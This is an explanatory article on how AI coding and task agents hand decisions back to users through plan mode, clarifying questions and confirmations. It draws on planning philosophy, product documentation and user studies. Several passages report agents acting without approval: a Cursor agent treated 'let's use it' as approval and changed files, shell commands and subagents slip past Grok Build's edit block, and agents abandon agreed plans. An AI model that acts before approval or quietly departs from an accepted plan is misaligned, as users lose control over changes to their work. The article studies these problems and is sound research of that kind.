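# Plan approval, clarifying questions and confirmations in AI agents, and whose plan results

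## What an instruction leaves undecided

Plan approval, clarifying questions and confirmations are three ways an AI agent hands decisions back to the person who gave it a task. They are needed because instructions leave choices open. A person who tells an agent "Book my trip to the Lisbon conference for under 900 euros" has set a goal and a spending limit, but someone must still choose the flight, the hotel and the card. Philosophers of action have written about such unfinished plans since the 1980s, and a theory of delegation from the 1990s covers cases where one party finishes a plan that another started.

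### How an agent works

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that works in a loop. It chooses an action such as a command, a click or a message, sees the result, and chooses again until it finishes the task. For years people used the word for many different things, and the programmer Simon Willison once gathered 211 definitions on Twitter. In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where an LLM is a large language model and a tool is any function the model may ask for, such as a web search or a file edit. He deliberately left the user out of the definition because in some systems another model sets the goal. OpenAI defines an agent as a system that "can do work independently on behalf of the user". Willison (2025) dismissed that wording as vague.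 It is vague about the mechanism, but it does include the person the system works for.

Anthropic's *Agent loop*, a documentation page for the software behind its coding agent Claude Code, illustrates the loop with a short example in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a single file.

1. The model asks to run the tests. The surrounding software runs them and returns the output, which contains three failures.
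2. The model asks for the contents of the file and of its tests, and the software supplies both.
3. The model edits the file and runs the tests again, and all three pass.
4. The model replies in plain text without asking for another tool, which ends the loop.

The user typed one line. The model then chose which files to read, what to change and how to check the change, basing each choice on the previous result. Larger tasks can take dozens of tool calls, so they leave more choices to the model. An agent that books trips works the same way, but with airline and hotel pages instead of test files.

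### Partial plans and what intentions do

People acting for themselves also normally have unfinished plans. The philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of intention on this fact, and his book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) distinguished intending from wanting, where many philosophers had tried to explain an intention as some combination of desire and belief. A person who knows she doesn't have time both to play basketball and to finish a paper today can rationally want to do both, but she can't rationally intend to do both.

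In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives two reasons for forming intentions ahead of time. Deliberation takes time, and people often have little time when they need to act. They also have to coordinate with one another and with their own later actions.

Neither reason calls for a complete plan. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988), which applies Bratman's theory to the design of artificial agents, distinguishes two ways a plan can be partial. It can leave stretches of time unplanned, as when someone has planned a lecture, a meeting and the school pick-up but nothing in between. It can also fix an end and leave the means open, as in the paper's example of a person who decides to pick up a book at the bookstore but puts off deciding which route to take and whether to pay by Visa or MasterCard. People plan from ends to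 means, and they have a good reason to stop partway. The world may change in ways nobody can foresee, so a detailed plan for the distant future is often wasted effort.

The person does have to fill in the plan eventually. Bratman calls this requirement means-end coherence. At any moment, a plan must have the subplans (the steps chosen to carry out one part of it) that the person believes it needs by then to succeed. The book buyer can decide how to pay a week ahead or on the way to the shop, but she has to choose by the time she reaches the till.

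An intention plays three roles in later reasoning. Bratman illustrates two of them with his plan to fly home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening.

The intention raises further questions about how to carry it out. Because he intends to take that flight, he has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. He can concentrate on that and ignore the many other things he might do with his Sunday.

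It also rules out options that conflict with it or with his other plans. An afternoon limousine would get him to the airport, but he has arranged to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules the limousine out. He weighs speed and convenience against cost only for the options that remain, a cab or a bus after the meeting. Bratman and his two co-authors describe this step as a filter, and they admit that a quick filter makes mistakes. A "leaky" filter lets through options that conflict with the person's plans, and a "clogged" one blocks options that would have been fine.

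The remaining job is to make the person track progress and adjust, though accounts of it vary. In the 1988 paper, plans shape the beliefs a person reasons from, so someone who plans to attend a meeting can take it for granted that she will be there. Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, says that plans "guide action". The version that includes tracking comes from *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), in which the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned Bratman's ideas into formal logic. Summarising it in *Cohen and Levesque*, a page of his survey of agent theories, Michael Wooldridge writes that people keep track of whether their attempts succeed and are inclined to try again when they fail. In the logic, the underlying commitment lasts until the agent believes either that it has reached the goal or that it never will.

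A person can track without reopening the question at every turn. Someone who has chosen the theatre over a concert, and finds at the door that tickets cost more than she expected, may do well to go in anyway, because reconsidering takes time and can upset other arrangements she has made around the evening. Bratman concludes that it can be reasonable to act on an earlier intention even where reconsidering would have changed it, provided the gain from changing is smaller than the burden of reconsidering.

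### Closed and open delegation

Bratman's traveller fills in his own plan. When a person gives a task to somebody else, the other party fills in part of the plan, and how much depends on how she specifies the task. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, of Italy's National Research Council, developed this idea in *Towards a Theory of Delegation for Agent-Based Systems* (1998) and restated it the following year in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*. They define delegation as including another's action in one's own plan. Formal accounts of collaborative planning examine the conditions for giving away part of a plan in more detail, but instructions require only a simple distinction.

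Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish closed delegation (they write "close") from open delegation. In closed delegation, the delegator specifies the task completely and expects the delegate only to execute it, as in "buy this ticket, at this fare, with this card". In open delegation, the delegator specifies the task incompletely, perhaps by naming only a result, and leaves the delegate to do the searching, the planning and some of the deciding between alternatives. They call the delegate's share of the deciding its discretion. An instruction can also leave open *when* to act, as in "rebook me if it becomes necessary", where the delegate has to judge what counts as necessary.

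Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that open delegation is not simply carelessness, because the delegator often cannot specify the task fully. Doing it well takes local and up-to-date knowledge that she lacks when she gives the instruction. The Lisbon user, for example, does not know which flights still have seats. On their view some openness always remains, since even a delegate with very detailed orders has to monitor and adapt its own actions. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* recommends open delegation under the heading "Delegate, don't dictate". It advises users to give context and direction, as they would to a capable colleague, and to leave the choice of files and commands to the agent.

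One drawback of open instructions, according to Falcone and Castelfranchi, is that the better a delegate is at solving problems for itself, the more likely it is to return something the delegator did not expect. They describe a range of help, starting with literal help, which is exactly what the delegator asked for. An agent that books the Lisbon trip and also reserves a restaurant is over-helping. An agent that was asked for a flight but gets the user there on time by train gives critical help, which achieves the same result by other means. At the far end is hyper-critical help, in which the delegate serves an interest the delegator had not considered and drops part of the task. An agent would do this if it noticed a clash in the user's calendar and signed her up for the conference's video stream instead of booking the trip. Falcone and Castelfranchi expect most conflicts over such help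 to resolve quickly, but they note that a change that looks sensible within one part of a plan can wreck another part.

Compared with Bratman's account, this shows where open delegation is fragile. The user's intention to go to Lisbon still raises the question of how to get there, and the agent can work on that, often faster than she could. It can also track progress and retry a failed payment. It is harder for the agent to rule out options that conflict with her other plans, because most of those plans are not in the instruction. Without them, it can miss conflicts. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe the extreme case, in which the delegator does not know how the delegate will do its part and the delegate does not know what the rest is for. The two then collaborate in "a plan that they do not share and that nobody knows fully".

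Software designers met this problem well before language models. *A Cognitive Framework for Delegation to an Assistive User Agent* (Myers and Yorke-Smith, 2005) describes an assistant that lets users give it tasks along with "advice", meaning guidance and preferences about how to carry them out. This advice closes some gaps in advance, but only the ones the user thinks of.

### The gaps in the Lisbon trip

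Suppose the conference runs from Wednesday morning to Friday noon, and the user is a manager at a software company. Her instruction leaves at least six gaps, meaning choices it does not settle.

| Gap | What the agent could choose | Does it matter to her? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Fly home on Friday, or on Saturday for less | Yes | Her daughter's birthday party is on Saturday morning |
| Airport | Either of two near her home | No | Both are about an hour away |
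| Fare | Cheap and non-refundable, or refundable | Yes | Her father is waiting for a date for surgery, and she may have to cancel |
| Hotel area | Beside the venue, or across town | No | She is happy to take the metro |
| Card | Either of her two cards | No | Both draw on the same account |
| Colleagues | Tell her team that she will be away, or stay silent | Yes | She wants her own boss to hear first |

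The wording of the instruction doesn't distinguish the rows marked "yes" from the others. Those rows matter because of her other plans and worries, and a different user could give the same instruction and care about the opposite rows. If her employer repaid only what she put on the company card, the card would matter and the fare might not. The agent may be able to find some of these facts, such as the party, in her calendar, but her father's surgery may not be written down anywhere.

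The gaps also affect one another, so it is risky to settle the unimportant ones first. Suppose the cheap fare is 180 euros and the refundable one 340, and three nights cost 570 euros beside the venue or 450 across town. Three of the four combinations come in under the limit, at 630, 750 and 790 euros, but the refundable fare with the hotel beside the venue comes to 910. If an agent starts with the hotel and sensibly picks the one beside the venue, the refundable fare no longer fits the limit. She does not care which hotel she gets, but she would object a good deal to losing the refund.

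The undecided details also have different deadlines. The agent needs the dates before it can book anything, and it needs a card only at payment. A note to colleagues can wait until after the booking, but nobody can take it back once the colleagues have read it.

Three designs give the user a say in choices like these. In plan mode, the agent may look but not change anything until the user accepts a written plan, so she would see the whole itinerary before any money was spent. With a clarifying question, the agent asks her to fill a gap in the instruction, such as the latest day she can get home. With a confirmation, the agent stops just before a consequential step, such as submitting a payment, and she allows or refuses it. A step is consequential if it has effects outside the workspace or is hard to undo. Products combine these designs. Claude Code has a plan mode, a tool the model can use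 to ask the user questions, and a manual setting in which it asks before each file edit or shell command.

Each of these takes some of her time and attention, and an agent that consulted her about all six gaps would save her little over booking the trip herself. Experiments can measure how much time and attention they take and whether they improve the results. It is less obvious what her approval accomplishes. Bratman, Israel and Pollack use "plan" for what someone has adopted and "recipe" for steps she merely knows would work. Until she adopts it, an itinerary on her screen is a recipe. Once she clicks "accept", it may become her plan, which she takes into account when a friend suggests dinner at home on the Thursday. Or she may only have let the agent go ahead with its plan, and will have to look up which day she flies back.

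## Showing a plan before acting

Plan mode is a standard feature of coding agents. It keeps the agent from changing anything until the user accepts a written plan. Microsoft researchers have built versions for web tasks and spreadsheets that let the user edit individual steps of the plan.

### From request to approval in Claude Code

*What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025), by the programmer Armin Ronacher, examines how Anthropic's coding agent implements plan mode. The sequence below comes from his findings and Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*.

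1. The user presses Shift+Tab or types "/plan" in front of her request. The model can also enter plan mode by itself, because Claude Code gives it a tool for doing so.
2. The model reads files and runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system, such as one that lists a folder) to learn how the project works.
3. It writes its plan into an ordinary text file.
4. It calls another tool to signal that the plan is ready. Claude Code then shows the user whatever the file contains.
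5. The user picks an answer. She can accept the plan and let the agent work in auto mode, where a second model reviews its actions in her place. She can accept it and approve each edit herself. Or she can keep planning and type what she wants changed. Before answering, she can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it.
6. Once she accepts, Claude Code leaves plan mode and the model starts editing.

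Either "yes" settles two matters at once, namely whether the plan is right and how closely she will watch the work.

Ronacher expected a long prompt behind all this but found a short one. It tells the model to understand the request by reading code and asking questions, design an approach, check the design against the request, and then write the final plan. The plan should be short enough to scan, name the important files, and include "only your recommended approach, not all alternatives". That last instruction keeps the plan readable, but it also hides the options the model considered and dropped.

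Ronacher concluded that, apart from the prompt, plan mode mainly adds the approval screen, which a user cannot bring up by asking for a plan in ordinary chat. He does without it and instead has the agent ask him questions, answers them in an editor, and revises a plan file with the agent over several rounds until he is fairly happy with it.

### What keeps the agent from starting early

The user has a say only if the agent waits for her answer. In December 2025 Ronacher found that Claude Code relied on instructions to make the model wait. In plan mode the model kept its file-editing tools and apparently used one of them to write the plan. Claude Code instructed it not to change anything else and repeated the reminder as the session went on. Ronacher had assumed that the tools would become read-only.

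Anthropic now describes a firmer rule, under which Claude Code blocks edits until the user accepts the plan. The exception is terminal sessions where the user has made available the "bypass permissions" setting, which skips almost all checks. Ronacher usually works with every permission granted, so he may have seen the exception, or Anthropic may have tightened the software since.

Shell commands are harder to control, because some only read files and others delete them. In a session with bypass permissions available, Claude Code lets nearly all shell commands run unchecked during planning. In other sessions, the second model from auto mode normally reviews them. If auto mode is unavailable, the user has to approve any command that isn't in a built-in read-only set.

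In plan mode, Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent that runs in a terminal, can by default use only the tools on a permitted list. Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin (2026), in *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*, promise research "without risk of eager code changes". According to Google's documentation, *Plan Mode*, a policy engine enforces the list. The agent may read and search files, search the web and ask the user questions, but it may write only text files in its plans folder. It can't run shell commands unless the user adds a rule allowing particular ones. Permissions the user gave while the agent was editing do not carry over into plan mode.

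Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, blocks less. It rejects the editing tools until the user accepts the plan, even if she has told it to approve everything. But xAI's *Plan Mode* warns that a shell command can still change a file by redirecting output to it. The block also doesn't apply to subagents, which the main agent starts to do parts of the work.

There is some evidence that instructions alone are not enough to keep an agent's planning separate from its execution. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a plan mode to a research version of Microsoft's agent for Excel. In early experiments, a single agent had the instructions for both planning and execution, and it sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet while planning or the plan while executing. The researchers then split the job between two agents. The planning agent can read the workbook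 but has no tool for changing it. The acting agent can read the plan and update the status of each step, but cannot rewrite it. Both agents see the same conversation, so the user does not have to repeat anything when one takes over from the other.

### What the user can change in the plan

Claude Code and Gemini CLI show the user the plan as text. In Gemini CLI, she can rewrite it or leave comments between the lines, such as Google's example, "Wait, shouldn't we use the existing `Logger` class here?" The agent revises the plan in response to the comments and asks for approval again. Before drafting the plan, Gemini CLI also discusses its strategy with the user and waits for her informal agreement, so she can object to the whole approach at that point.

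A plan written as text can contain anything, but changing it takes some effort. Magentic-UI, a prototype agent from Microsoft Research that browses the web, writes code and handles files, instead shows an editable list of steps. A coordinating model divides the work among several specialised agents, so each step has a title, some details and the name of the agent that will carry it out. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) considered making the plan a small computer program, which could express more complicated plans but which fewer users could read.

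They also explain why editing a plan matters even when the request is clear. A user asks the agent to buy a charger for her Surface laptop, and the agent sensibly plans to look on Amazon. If she knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells the charger, she can correct that step. The agent had little reason to ask her where to look, because her request was clear, but she could see its choice in the plan.

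Kumar and colleagues went furthest in making the plan easy to handle. They limited their agent to seven steps of one sentence each and told it to leave out low-level implementation details so that the user can concentrate on what she wants. In their example, a user named Khushi asks for a household budget. The agent asks about the time period and her sources of income, then lists its steps. She edits one step to remove an irrelevant category for debt payments, and asks in the chat for a chart of her spending. She runs the plan through step 4, looks at the half-built budget, and lets the agent finish. The list stays on screen throughout, with each step marked as pending, in progress or done.

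Running part of a plan suits spreadsheets better than code, because a half-finished budget can show whether the work is heading in the right direction, while a half-finished program may not run at all. Kumar and colleagues surveyed Claude Code, VS Code, Cursor, Cline and the spreadsheet agent Shortcut AI in June 2026 and found that none offered partial execution or let the user edit individual steps in place. Some products come close. *Agent mode and Plan mode*, from the data company Snowflake, describes how a user can cancel a plan halfway and later have the agent continue from the last completed step. But the user has to interrupt the agent at the right moment, whereas Khushi chose her stopping point in advance. Microsoft has since released a plan mode for Excel based on the prototype.

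| Tool | Form of the plan | How the user changes it | What counts as acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Text file | Rewrites it in a text editor, or replies in words | A "yes" on the approval screen |
| Gemini CLI | Text file | Rewrites it, comments between the lines, or replies in words | A "yes" on the approval screen |
| Grok Build | Text file | Comments on chosen lines, or asks for changes | Pressing "a" on the approval screen |
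| Magentic-UI | List of steps | Edits the list, or replies in words | Pressing "Accept" or typing "accept" |
| Excel prototype | At most seven one-sentence steps | Adds, deletes, reorders or rewrites steps, or replies in words | Pressing a button to run all the steps, or those up to a chosen one |

The user can also reject the plan by pressing Escape in Gemini CLI or "q" in Grok Build. Pressing "q" also turns plan mode off.

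### What real plan files contain

Most plans stay on the user's computer. According to Cursor's *Plan Mode*, for example, the editor saves them in the user's home folder unless she moves them into the project. Some developers do add plans to a project's shared files. For *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) searched 36,710 software projects on the code-hosting site GitHub in May 2026, looking for text files in the folders that Cursor, Claude Code and Gemini CLI use for plans. They found 85 files in ten projects, 72 from Cursor and 13 from Claude Code. Cursor had introduced its plan mode only in October 2025, so the practice was still new.

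The average file ran to 876 words, and the longest to 5,227. That is a good deal more than seven sentences. Two researchers read the sections of each file and sorted them by content. These were the most informative categories:

| Kind of section | Files that contain it (of 85) |
|---|---|
| Implementation steps | 54 |
| Files and locations to change | 46 |
| Tests and other checks | 40 |
| Architecture and design | 26 |
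| Design constraints and decisions | 21 |

Most of the plans give the order of work, and about half specify where in the project it will happen. Only a quarter have a section on constraints and decisions, which is the natural place to record choices the user might want to change, though the steps can also include such choices. None of the 85 files was mainly intended to clarify requirements or explore alternative designs.

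These figures mostly describe the habits of one developer, who contributed 67 of the 85 files across two projects. A single project supplied 66 of the files. In the 19 files from the other nine projects, implementation steps were still the most common kind of section, but the other kinds ranked in a different order. The project records also do not show whether the agent or a developer drafted a given plan, or whether anyone used it.

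Abubakar and colleagues suggest that a plan should contain at least the steps, the files and the checks, and that a plan without them probably gives the agent too little to work with. A plan that contains all three can still leave out things the user cares about.

### An example: "add user login"

Suppose a developer looks after the booking website of a climbing gym. Customers currently book by typing in their names, and she asks a coding agent to "add user login". The agent reads the code and proposes this plan:

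1. Add a password field to the customer table, storing passwords only in scrambled form.
2. Build pages for signing up and logging in with an email address and password.
3. Keep customers signed in with a session cookie, a small file in the browser that identifies them.
4. Show the "my bookings" page only to customers who have logged in.
5. Write tests for signing up, logging in and logging out.

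The plan names the sign-in method, so if she would rather have customers sign in with their Google accounts, she can change step 2. But the plan leaves at least three gaps.

The plan leaves out how long a session lasts. Thirty days would be convenient for customers at home, but on the shared computer in the gym's lobby, the next person could see the last customer's bookings. The plan also leaves out the wording of the error messages. "No account with this address" would help someone who has mistyped her email, but it would also let a stranger find out who belongs to the gym by trying addresses. Finally, the plan doesn't specify whether the agent will write the password code itself or use a library of ready-made code. If it picks a library the developer doesn't know, she will have to install its security updates for years.

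The model will settle all three gaps while it writes the code. She can fill them beforehand by adding to the plan, but only if she notices them, and a missing line is harder to spot than a wrong one. The drafter decides how much detail she sees. If the agent weighed a thirty-day session against a thirty-minute one, an instruction to include only the recommended approach gives it a reason to leave that comparison out of the plan. A plan that listed every file the agent would change would give her a clue about the library, because the list would include the file that records the project's libraries. A plan of seven one-sentence steps with no low-level details would probably omit that clue.

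Anthropic's training lesson *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* advises users to ask, before they accept a plan, what the change could break, which step is the riskiest and which options the agent passed over. By the lesson's standard, a plan is finished when an engineer who never saw the conversation could carry it out from the text alone. The login plan does not meet that standard, since two engineers working from it could easily deliver different session lengths. The lesson's sample plan, for a page on which customers check the status of insurance claims, is short but includes a section on risks. One risk is that another system accepts only 50 requests a second, so the new page has to store recent answers instead of asking again each time.

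The model that carries out the plan also has to deal with its gaps, and it may not be the model that wrote the plan. By default, Gemini CLI plans with a stronger, slower model and switches to a faster one once the user approves the plan. If the plan does not give a session length, the faster model chooses it. An optional setting in Claude Code adds another choice to the approval screen that accepts the plan and erases the planning conversation. If the gym's developer picked it after the lobby computer had come up only in the chat, and not in the plan, the agent would no longer have that information when it wrote the login code.

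### Obstacles that the plan did not foresee

The agent writes its plan before changing anything. In the login example, it might reach step 1 and find that 40 customers share email addresses because parents booked for their children, so an email address doesn't always identify one customer. The agent could merge the accounts, ask those customers for a second address or introduce usernames. The accepted plan includes none of these options, and merging accounts would be hard to undo.

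An agent that is allowed to run commands while planning can prevent some of these surprises by looking at the data. Others appear only when the new code runs. Bratman and his co-authors saw the same risk in detailed human plans.

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, using four models and eight variations of a plan, on two collections of programming problems. Without an explicit plan, the agent fell back on routines from its training, which were often incomplete. It solved more problems with a standard plan, but did worse with a poor plan than with none. The researchers supplied the plans and no user reviewed them, so the study did not measure the value of approval. The results do suggest that a user who accepts a seriously flawed plan may get a worse result than if she had let the agent start without one.

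### Replies that the agent takes for approval

Some failures happen when an agent mistakes a reply for approval of its plan. In *Plan mode executes on ambiguous phrasing* (2026), a bug report on Cursor's forum, a user describes discussing a heading for the plan document with the agent. When he said "let's use it", meaning that the agent should add the heading, the agent carried out the whole plan and changed his files. He had expected plan mode to block edits until he explicitly said to go ahead. A Cursor employee replied that the agent should not leave plan mode automatically unless the user's settings allow it. The problem happened to him again. Staff could not reproduce it but later reported that an update had fixed it.

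Buttons and shortcuts can also be misleading. In *Question about plan mode*, another thread on the same forum, a user recalls pressing "Build" to have the agent write up the plan they had been discussing. He took "building a plan" to mean creating one, but the button started execution. In Claude Code, Shift+Tab normally switches between modes, including out of plan mode, but on the approval screen it accepts the plan. Anthropic therefore tells users who want to leave plan mode from that screen to press Escape first.

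The Excel prototype avoids the problem with wording by switching to execution only when the user clicks a button marked for that purpose. Grok Build always opens its approval screen, even when the plan is empty or the user has chosen to approve everything automatically. When a script runs Gemini CLI and nobody is there to answer, it approves its own plan and carries it out without asking for further permission.

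### When the agent departs from the plan

An agent may depart from a plan after the user has accepted it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when people delegate tasks to agents, counts 763 cases (11.5 percent of its total) in which an agent deviated from the course the user expected, including some in which it abandoned an agreed plan. Only 117 cases concerned the plan itself, as when a user spent a long time reviewing a plan because the agent kept proposing unnecessary components. In another 35, the agent failed to adapt when circumstances changed. Some of the 763 deviations may not have involved a written plan, and because the study collects failures, it cannot show how often agents keep to their plans.

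What counts as a departure also matters. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) scores agents by comparing their actions with the plans they announced. Extra actions lower the score only if they replace a planned step or prevent its completion. If the agent openly revises its plan, the evaluator judges it against the new version. That is a fair way to measure whether agents finish what they set out to do, but a user who accepted the original plan would want a stricter test. On the gym's website, an agent could complete all five steps, email every customer a link for choosing a password, and still get full marks. It could also get full marks after dropping step 4 if it openly revised its plan first.

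Liu and colleagues found that repeating the plan to the agent at intervals reduced violations and improved its results. But these reminders only help the agent follow the existing plan, not handle situations the plan does not cover, such as the 40 shared email addresses.

Most coding agents do not reopen the plan at that point. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Grok Build all end plan mode when the user accepts. To plan again in Claude Code, either she or the model has to switch the mode back on. Whether she notices that the agent is merging accounts depends largely on which "yes" she chose. If she approves each edit, she sees the code for the merge before it goes into the project. In auto mode, the second model checks for actions that go beyond her request, and it may well treat the merge as part of adding login.

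In Anthropic's lesson, the user saves the accepted plan with the project's code, and whenever the work departs from the plan, the agent or the user updates the file in the same commit (a set of changes saved together). A reviewer later compares the finished code with the plan, which can expose a departure before the new code reaches customers, although the agent has already done the work. The practice also takes discipline. Of the 85 plan files that Abubakar and colleagues collected, 78 appeared in a single commit and only seven changed afterwards. The work may have matched those 78 plans, or nobody may have gone back to update them.

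After each round of work, Magentic-UI's coordinating model records whether the current step is complete and whether the plan needs to change. If the plan needs to change, the system drafts a new one and waits for the user to approve it. On the gym's website, this would give the developer a say in how the shared addresses are handled, provided that the model treated them as a reason to replan. It would not help with the session length, because a thirty-day session is consistent with every step she accepted.

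## What experiments find when users review and edit plans

The gym's developer would have had to read the plan closely to catch the missing session length. In the largest experiment on this kind of review, people trusted flawed plans about as often as correct ones, and their edits made good plans slightly worse. Smaller studies have looked at what users change, whether the changes help, and whether users feel the result is theirs.

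### Editing good plans and flawed ones

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, recruited 347 people online and gave each of them six everyday tasks to do with an AI agent in a simulated environment. They analysed the results of 248, after excluding everyone who failed an attention check and four people who produced mostly low-quality plans. For each task the agent wrote a plan with numbered steps and then carried it out one step at a time. The researchers divided the participants into four groups:

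- One group had to accept both the plan and the agent's actions.
- One group could rewrite, add, delete or split steps in the plan, but had no say once the agent started.
- One group could not change the plan, but checked each action before the agent took it and could correct it.
- One group did both.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model that is now several generations out of date. The researchers chose three tasks where the agent's plan was flawed and three where it was correct. They scored every final plan from 1 to 5 and compared the results with an answer key.

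| Task | Starting plan (1 to 5) | Plan after editing (two groups) | Trusted the plan | Correct result, user not involved | Correct result, user involved throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | 2 | 2.3 and 2.4 | 89% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 2.9 and 2.9 | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | 3 | 2.7 and 2.9 | 90% | 44% | 52% |
| Weekday alarm | 5 | 4.3 and 4.8 | 94% | 95% | 82% |
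| Return flight | 5 | 4.6 and 4.8 | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| Week in Japan | 5 | 4.7 and 4.6 | 81% | 6% | 22% |

The trust figures come from the 63 people who could not change anything, so all of them judged the same plans. They answered yes or no to whether they trusted that carrying out the plan could give a correct outcome. On average, 86 percent trusted a flawed plan and 87 percent trusted a correct one.

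The researchers tested whether involvement gives people what they call calibrated trust, which means trusting a plan that scored 5 and distrusting one that scored lower. Letting people edit the plan did not improve their judgment. All four groups judged about half of the plans correctly, which is also what someone would achieve by trusting every plan.

Editing helped with the currency task, where the starting plan was worst, but it lowered the average score of the TV repair plan and of all three correct plans. Part of that drop was inevitable, since an edit can't raise a plan above the top score of 5. But editing also hurt results on the alarm task, where the agent succeeded 95 percent of the time when nobody intervened and 75 percent when people edited the plan and then left the agent to carry it out.

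He and his co-authors do not establish how the edits did harm, but deletions may have been one cause. Participants used the delete button 394 times, more than the buttons for adding and splitting steps combined. Deleting a step also deleted everything nested under it, including details the agent needed in order to act. Some participants found the plans far too detailed, and some asked for an undo button. Someone who deletes steps to make a plan easier to read may also delete a detail the agent needs, such as a date.

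Across all six tasks, the rate of correct results was 54 percent with no user involvement and 56 percent with involvement throughout, a difference too small to be meaningful. People who could edit plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration on a standard workload questionnaire than people who couldn't, and they had less confidence in the plans. The researchers estimated that the study would take 30 minutes and paid the group that did both jobs for an extra ten.

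Because the participants had no wishes of their own about the flight or the alarm, the researchers could measure whether an edit brought the plan closer to the answer key, but not whether it brought the plan closer to what somebody wanted. For example, the flight task mentions an important meeting next Wednesday and then asks for tickets for tomorrow, and a real traveller would have known which day she meant.

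### Why flawed plans look right

In the currency task, the user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars. The agent's plan put both transactions into one step, but the software could turn each step into only one action, so it carried out one transaction and skipped the other. The step looks correct to a reader who doesn't know that rule. The participants had learned the rule in a tutorial, but most of those who could have split the step didn't fix the plan.

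He and colleagues attribute this to the plans seeming trustworthy at first glance, since all of them had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the task required. One participant found the planning challenging and wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

Some of this trust was more reasonable than the plan scores suggest. The credit card plan scored only 3, but the agent got the right result from it 78 percent of the time. The plan for the Japan trip was correct, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that did not match the request, and it succeeded 6 percent of the time when nobody intervened. Checking each action raised that to 23 percent, and this was the only task in which checking actions clearly improved the result. About a third of all attempts that started from a top-scoring plan still ended in a wrong result, mostly because the agent filled in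 a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action, which even a perfect review of the plan would not have caught.

Newer models are much less likely to fail on a step that contains two actions, but their plans can still look better than they are. *PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that operates a computer through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing. The researchers recorded 25 sequences of actions in a browser and an office program, had a model write an instruction for each, and then let the agent plan from the instruction alone. The agent could carry out almost every step in its plans (a score of 0.97 out of 1). But the plans covered only about three fifths of the phases in the original sequences, such as filtering a table or selecting an entry, and often put them in a different order. Some of the differences may have been equally good ways to do the task,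 so the scores may exaggerate the problem. Still, a user who checks only whether the agent could carry out each step would approve nearly all of them and miss what the plan left out.

### Similar workbooks, better ratings

Plan review looks better when studies ask people how they liked it. Kumar and colleagues tested their Excel prototype in February 2026 with 24 regular spreadsheet users. Each person did two similar tasks, one in plan mode and one with an agent that started editing at once. Some built a household budget and a personal schedule, and others searched large tables for a holiday destination and a film to watch. Both versions used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

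| Average per task | With plan mode | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Turns in the conversation | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Turns spent refining the workbook | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Distinct requirements the person stated | 6.5 | 6.4 |

People who had agreed on a plan asked for fewer changes afterwards, but planning took more time than it saved. The finished workbooks were very similar. A typical budget had 9 kinds of content with plan mode and 10.5 without, though the agent without plan mode spread them over more than twice as many tables. In the search tasks, people filtered and sorted the data by about the same number of columns with and without plan mode.

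Most participants nevertheless preferred plan mode. They enjoyed it more, found it easier to explain what they wanted, and felt better able to steer the agent. The preference was strong among people building something new and weak among those searching data. Nine people who tended to state many requirements at the start enjoyed the other agent more. One participant said that if he had to plan that much, he might as well do the work himself.

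Plan mode may improve the experience without improving the output because people find it more pleasant to say what they want beforehand than to send work back. They stated about as many requirements in both versions (last row of the table), but stated them earlier with plan mode. Without plan mode, 35 percent of new requirements came up after the person had seen a draft. With it, 10 percent did, and 37 percent came in reply to the agent's questions.

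Kumar and colleagues also suggest that the agent's choices about what belongs in a household budget may have shaped the workbook in both versions. The agent decided what to ask about, and only 10 of the 24 people changed the first plan it proposed.

The workbooks may also have differed in ways the researchers did not count. For example, a budget can have the right number of categories but the wrong ones for a particular family. However, 22 participants were very satisfied with the workbook they made in plan mode and 23 with the other one, which gives little support to this possibility.

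Fourteen participants praised being able to edit or rearrange the steps, but only two edited the list. The researchers call this "control without action" and argue that it has value in itself. It may, because a person who sees a plan and finds nothing to change still learns something about what the agent will do. But feeling in control is poor evidence that users influenced the result, and there was little sign that they did here.

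The study also favoured plan mode in small ways. A researcher ran each session and demonstrated plan mode's buttons, while the other version got a plainer introduction. Most of the questions asked people which tool they preferred, which can produce a clear difference from a slight preference. Because plan mode combined questions, an editable list and partial execution, the experiment cannot show which of these features people liked.

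### What people change

How often people edit plans depends a lot on the setting. In the currency task study, 104 of the 121 people who could edit plans changed at least one of the six, and they earned a small bonus for each high-quality plan. The spreadsheet users saw only one plan and got no bonus, and fewer than half changed it.

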